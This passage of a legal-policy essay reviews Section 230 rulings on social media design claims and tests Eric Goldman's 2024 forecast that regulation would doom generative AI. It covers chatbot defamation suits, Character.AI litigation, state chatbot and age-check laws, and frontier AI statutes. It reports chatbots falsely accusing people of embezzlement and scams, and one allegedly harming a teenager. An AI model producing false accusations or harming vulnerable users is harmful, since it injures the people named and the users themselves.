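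The car dealer's case suggests this goes too far. The dealer could complain that the site put the harsh review at the top of the page, but the position hurts the dealer only because of what the review says, so the claim would still fail under the Massachusetts test. A claim about compulsive use is different, since a feed of harmless videos might cause the same injury. The newspaper comparison works better for ranking than for autoplay, which has no obvious equivalent in print.

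Design claims can be expensive. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in damages, and a Los Angeles jury then awarded a young woman $3 million in compensation from Meta and YouTube. Goldman thought similar cases could cost many tens of billions of dollars in total, but he noted that appeals might reduce or erase the verdicts. Meta later asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, making much the same argument as Goldman, that the woman was addicted to other people's content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

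### The August 2026 ruling

Thousands of similar suits are before a single federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She held that Section 230 barred some claims, but she let others proceed. Meta appealed without waiting for a trial.

Normally a party can appeal only when the case is over. To appeal earlier under a narrow exception, Meta had to show, among other things, that an appeal after trial would come too late. This depended on whether Section 230 gives immunity from suit or only a defense to liability. Immunity from suit is a right not to face a trial, which a later appeal can't restore, whereas an appeals court can still enforce a defense to liability after trial by overturning the verdict.

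On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (FindLaw) that Section 230 is only a defense to liability, and dismissed the appeal. Meta had argued that the statute bars lawsuits because it says "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote the opinion, read those words as an ordinary preemption clause and pointed to other statutes in which Congress had expressly granted immunity from suit. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the design claims.

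Goldman had written six months earlier that much of the statute's "magic" is procedural, and the ruling weakens that procedural protection. A judge in California can still dismiss the car dealer's suit at the outset. But if the judge wrongly refuses, the site generally has no automatic right to an immediate appeal. It must first pay for discovery and perhaps a trial, which adds at least $85,000 by Engine's figures. A site that can't afford this will settle, and no appeals court will correct the mistake. The dealer's lawyer, who once expected to lose quickly, therefore has more reason to sue.

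Critics of the ruling made similar points. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) recalled that Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, spent four more years in court after the Ninth Circuit denied it protection for one feature, and then won. It also cited Jeff Kosseff, a historian of the statute, who says the negotiators added the "cause of action" sentence to stop lawsuits. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warned that small services would remove posts in response to spurious threats. EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, took the other side in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) and regarded Meta's appeal as premature.

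The change is smaller than Techdirt's headline implies. The Ninth Circuit had never recognized an automatic right to this kind of appeal, and the Tenth Circuit, the only appeals court to decide the question, had rejected it in 2016. A trial judge can still permit an early appeal, although Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta's request for one in an earlier round. An early appeal also doesn't guarantee a better result, since Meta lost the one that the Massachusetts court allowed, as Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reported.

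Some Ninth Circuit judges had already expressed doubts about the statute. That May, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman (2026) criticized the panel hearing a suit that blamed Facebook's algorithms for contributing to the destruction of two women's villages in Myanmar. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

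Courts still use Section 230 to dismiss ordinary lawsuits over content moderation. In the fall of 2026, the Ninth Circuit relied on it to uphold the dismissal of a Canadian news site's suit over a canceled Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. Goldman considers the near disappearance of such suits one of the statute's main achievements.

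Goldman believes Section 230 has no powerful public supporters left in Congress. In his anniversary essay of February 2026, he predicted that a repeal bill would pass by overwhelming margins if it reached a vote. Senator Dick Durbin had just held an event calling for the section to expire, which Techdirt covered in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026). Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators still hoped in November to use the annual defense bill to pass online safety legislation. Congress had not repealed Section 230 by early December.

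## Generative AI and state regulation: a 2024 forecast and what followed

Congress has never passed an equivalent of Section 230 for generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. In a lecture at Marquette on April 16, 2024, Goldman predicted that lawmakers would instead ruin the technology with a "regulatory tsunami", so much new law that it would overwhelm the young technology and might wipe it out. In *Why Generative AI is Doomed*, Goldman (2024) called the lecture his first contribution to the academic literature on AI and described his stance as contrarian.

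### Why AI would fare worse than the internet

Goldman's printed lecture *Generative AI Is Doomed* (2024) compares the reception of AI with that of the early internet. In the mid-1990s, regulators often admitted that they could not foresee what people would do with the internet, and mostly left it alone. They began regulating AI at once. According to a software trade group, state legislatures introduced more than 400 AI bills in the first 38 days of 2024, six times as many as in the same period of 2023. Goldman cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of legislating without knowing how a technology will develop. The near-final draft in 2022 did not account for generative AI, and the drafters had to add it in a hurry.

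He offered four explanations for the difference. Science fiction had rarely depicted anything like the internet, but it had portrayed murderous AI for decades. In the 1990s the public was optimistic about technology, whereas by 2022 many people blamed it for social ills and disliked its largest companies, a mood known as the "techlash". The internet had also stayed out of party politics for years, but partisans now search every new tool for political bias and always find examples, because publishing requires prioritizing some content over the rest. Finally, the online services of the mid-1990s were small, while OpenAI had already raised more than $13 billion when Goldman spoke.

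The size of the companies matters because rich ones do not always oppose regulation. They can absorb the cost of compliance, which may keep poorer rivals out. Goldman therefore thought OpenAI's calls for regulation were probably an attempt to hinder competitors. He also thought AI companies could probably use other people's copyrighted material without paying, but that the largest might agree to license fees anyway because the fees would make entry more expensive.

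Goldman's list omits the possibility that people fear AI because it is dangerous. He opened by setting aside predictions of "misanthropic and murderous AI", and he described generative AI as under human control and not autonomous, which fits the chatbots of 2024 better than later systems. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously will see part of the hostility as a reaction to the technology itself. They will find the comparison with the 1990s much weaker, since few people then saw bulletin boards as a catastrophic risk.

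### The missing protections

Section 230 preempted many state laws about user-generated content and so discouraged legislators from writing them. The Supreme Court also limited regulation in 1997 by giving the internet the highest level of First Amendment protection. Goldman was not confident that AI would receive the same protection, partly because the Court has changed and partly because nobody has settled who "creates" a model's output.

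Without either protection, he expected three kinds of bad law. Lawmakers would pass ignorant laws because they misunderstood the technology or were caught up in a moral panic. They would pass censorial laws to control what models generate, and partisan laws that did so to win arguments over subjects such as vaccines or abortion. Even sensible laws would become a growing burden if each state wrote its own.

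Goldman predicted that AI would stop being useful for writing and research, or that only a few large companies offering it would survive. In the second case, their power would provoke more regulation, which would raise costs and drive out more rivals. He had no real remedy. He called a new statutory immunity an "ivory-tower fantasy" and suggested dropping the name "AI" because it frightens people.

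### Who is responsible for a false statement?

The lecture gives four possible answers to who is responsible for an output: the company that runs the model, the user, both or neither. *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows how much the choice matters. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

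If the company that runs the model is the publisher, Walters can sue OpenAI for libel as he could a newspaper, and OpenAI can use the same First Amendment defenses. If the model only carries out instructions, the words are Riehl's. But Riehl had asked for a summary, not an accusation, and he was also the person who read it. Libel requires a statement to reach someone other than its author and its target, so Walters would have no claim unless Riehl passed it on. If OpenAI and Riehl are co-creators, they might share liability, though Goldman knew of no clear precedent for that. If neither is responsible, Walters has no one to sue.

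Goldman did not choose among the four. He pointed out that users can check an output before they rely on it or spread it, which might justify giving them more of the responsibility. That argument works well for a lawyer drafting a brief, but less well for someone in Walters's position, who cannot correct the answer before another person reads it.

The suit was apparently the first to claim that a chatbot had defamed someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The judge asked what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, so she came closest to treating the company as the publisher. Walters still lost. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and he admitted he had suffered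 no damage.

Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case was too weak to offer many lessons, but he saw a danger in the judge's use of industry practice to measure care, because OpenAI, as the "big dog", largely sets that practice. A smaller company with less to spend on preventing errors might fail the same test. Disputes over industry standards would also send more cases to discovery.

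A Munich court was much harder on its defendant, Google, in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had confused two publishers with other businesses and falsely linked them to scams. The court temporarily barred Google from spreading the claims and held that the summaries were Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*. American courts still face harder cases than Walters's. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a libel suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who has a novel theory for proving "actual malice", the fault that public figures must show.

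### Does Section 230 cover AI output?

In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), Section 230's co-author Christopher Cox says the law is no defense when ChatGPT creates the content, because it covers only information from others. The article also quotes Jess Miers, a law professor and former student of Goldman's who made the lecture's illustrations with AI. She thinks AI companies at least partly create what their models write and so fall outside the statute, but she wants a new immunity designed for AI. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Chinmayi Sharma, another law professor, says the immunity often still applies when AI only extracts other people's words, as a search engine does, but that a chatbot's new text looks like the company's own speech. EFF (2026) would leave the mixed cases to the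 courts.

Goldman has been more reserved. He did not analyze in the lecture whether the existing statute applies to AI, but he came closer to addressing the question in a 2026 post about fraudulent advertisements.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over swindlers' ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the swindlers had used Advantage+ Creative, Meta's AI tool for advertisers. Someone who asks the tool for an ad promising astronomical weekly returns gets several versions, with extra wording and images that are predicted to be effective. On March 24, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg of California refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He wrote that the swindlers had inspired the language but that it was "still the creation of Meta". The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he held that Section 230 did protect Meta against people who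 complained only that its algorithms had spread such ads.

In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) wrote that "one way of reading" *Bouck* is that Section 230 covers a model's verbatim copies of other people's material but not new material it generates. He did not say whether he agreed with that reading, but he criticized the judge for dismissing Meta's point that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. He thought this point raised the question of when a machine "knows" something, and that the judge had barely considered that question.

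Although the victims got past Section 230, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because the claim that Meta had helped write false ads for shares was a securities claim, and a 1998 federal statute bars such suits under state law. A second judge applied the same reasoning to two similar cases in July. *Bouck* is therefore a trial judge's view of unproven allegations, although it resembles a 2024 ruling in *Forrest v. Meta*, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* pointed out.

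### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Goldman's doubts about the First Amendment have held up so far. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother blamed his conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit and did not invoke Section 230. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticized her analysis on that point as cursory. She also refused an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reported that the parties were close to settling by January 2026. A settlement would keep a higher court from deciding in that case whether such output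 is speech.

The disagreement is partly about whether chatbot output is speech. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families suing Character.AI, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that the output is a "process of statistical correlation" and doesn't communicate anyone's thoughts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, replied that without protection a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders, which is the kind of partisan regulation Goldman fears. Mary Anne Franks, a critic of Section 230, argued that calling the output speech would not settle such cases, because the law doesn't protect threats or incitement. If she is right, courts could strike down a law that dictates a chatbot's politics and still hear a claim that a chatbot groomed a child.

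### Chatbot laws and age checks

State legislators acted without waiting for the courts. In October 2025 California enacted SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexual material that minors see. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* noted that injured users can sue. Oregon and Washington also allow private suits, with damages set by statute, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). These laws control a model's output, as the lecture predicted, but suicide and sexual content for children are narrower subjects than the culture wars Goldman had in mind.

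Goldman's more developed objection to child-safety laws concerns age checks. *The “Segregate-and-Suppress” Approach to Regulating Child Safety Online*, his 2025 article, examines laws that require services to separate minors from adults and then withhold material from the minors. A service can't identify minors without checking everyone, so adults must also prove their age, and the process creates sensitive records that could leak. Goldman argued that such laws inevitably harm some minors as well. For instance, a teenager who can't safely ask a question at home may lose the only other place to ask it.

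In *Why I Emphatically Oppose Online Age Verification Mandates*, Goldman ranked these mandates among the greatest threats to a free internet. He also gave a New Zealand parliamentary committee 13 objections to them in ten minutes (*My Testimony Against Mandatory Online Age Authentication*). The US Supreme Court was not persuaded by this kind of argument in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. In *Read the Published Version of My Paper Against Mandatory Online Age Authentication* (2025), Goldman called the ruling "a devastating blow to the Internet" but argued that laws reaching beyond material obscene for minors could still be challenged.

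In May 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the GUARD Act, which would require age checks for chatbots, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. Goldman's privacy objection to such checks applies fully to general chatbots, which people ask about their health and legal troubles. It is weaker for apps that only simulate a romantic partner, since an adult who declines the check loses access to much less information. His article calls for a "wider and more thoughtful toolkit" to protect children, a less concrete proposal for legislators to enact than an age limit.

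### The fight over state laws

In 2025 Congress considered blocking much of this state legislation. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that a provision in that year's budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically target AI. It would have protected AI companies less than Section 230 protects websites, because it would not have blocked suits like *Garcia*, which rely on general law that applies to any business. The House passed the bill with the moratorium, but on July 1 the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the Senate's decision a clear rejection.

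President Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025, creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then told Utah legislators that their AI transparency bill was "unfixable", according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation*. An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, so state AI laws stay in force unless Congress preempts them or a court blocks them.

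In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argued that states should be free to regulate AI because it is already doing harm, Congress seems unable to act, and both parties have reasons to protect consumers. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the opposition to the moratorium, had warned that it would let large companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Sanders and Schneier answered the complaint that companies can't comply with a patchwork of state laws by arguing that carmakers and other consumer industries do so.

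The comparison with cars is not entirely fair to Goldman, who worries about small companies. A two-person startup can reach users in every state on its first day but has no compliance department. Still, the state laws may differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Orrick found that nearly all the new chatbot laws require a clear notice that the user is talking to a machine. One well-written notice could satisfy many of them.

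### The forecast in December 2026

Goldman was right about the volume of bills. The law firm Goodwin (2025) also called it a "tsunami", reporting that states considered nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, passed about a fifth of them, and considered more than 1,000 in the first half of 2025. By the spring of 2026, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) was tracking more than 200 state AI laws.

The number of bills is a poor measure of their effect. Most of those from 2025 were harmless, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026). Some set up committees to study AI, and others punished people who distribute AI-generated child pornography. Regulators also haven't moved only in the direction Goldman expected. In Europe, negotiators agreed in 2026 to simplify parts of the AI Act before most of it took effect.

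Generative AI has not disappeared. More than a billion people use AI, including for the writing and research that Goldman said regulation would eliminate or make useless. He gave no date, and several important laws take effect only in 2027 or later, so a defender could say that the wave of regulation has yet to arrive. But in the abstract of the journal version, *Generative AI is Doomed* (2025), he called for a new regulatory approach "quickly", and AI has grown enormously without one. His milder claim, that regulation will deprive society of uses of AI that nobody gets to invent, is much harder to test, and he says in the lecture that "we'll never know what could have been".

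The prediction that only a few large companies would survive depends on who bears the costs of regulation, and the main state laws on the most advanced models put those costs on the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026. California's SB 53 has required published frameworks since January 2026. Illinois will add annual independent audits of large developers in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 analysis, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Startups with little revenue owe none of the duties reserved for large developers, so these laws are poor evidence that compliance costs shut out newcomers. The laws also address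 catastrophic risks, which Goldman's lecture left aside.

Chatbot laws give his argument better support. Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots embedded in other products and has no exemption for them, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, so it could reach a small company that adds a chatbot to its website. Private lawsuits add a risk that such a company can't easily estimate. Even so, a market with few leading AI companies would not prove Goldman right, because building the models was expensive before most of these laws existed. He had compared the industry to polo, the "Sport of Kings", because of that expense.

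Goldman's suspicion of the largest companies has some support too. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has helped write state chatbot bills while seeking exemptions for some of its own products. If Google gets those exemptions, a startup could face rules that a similar Google product escapes. Goldman describes a slightly different case, in which a large company accepts a burden because its rivals can't bear it, but the rivals would suffer either way.

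Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed much stricter rules in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading companies and to let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. Goldman had made the same accusation against OpenAI two and a half years earlier.

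Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic and could delay its best models, so they would be an unlikely way to seek an advantage over small companies, which the rules would not cover. They could still protect the leading companies from a rival that was about to catch up. The effect would depend on details Congress has not written, such as the threshold at which the duties begin and who conducts the tests.
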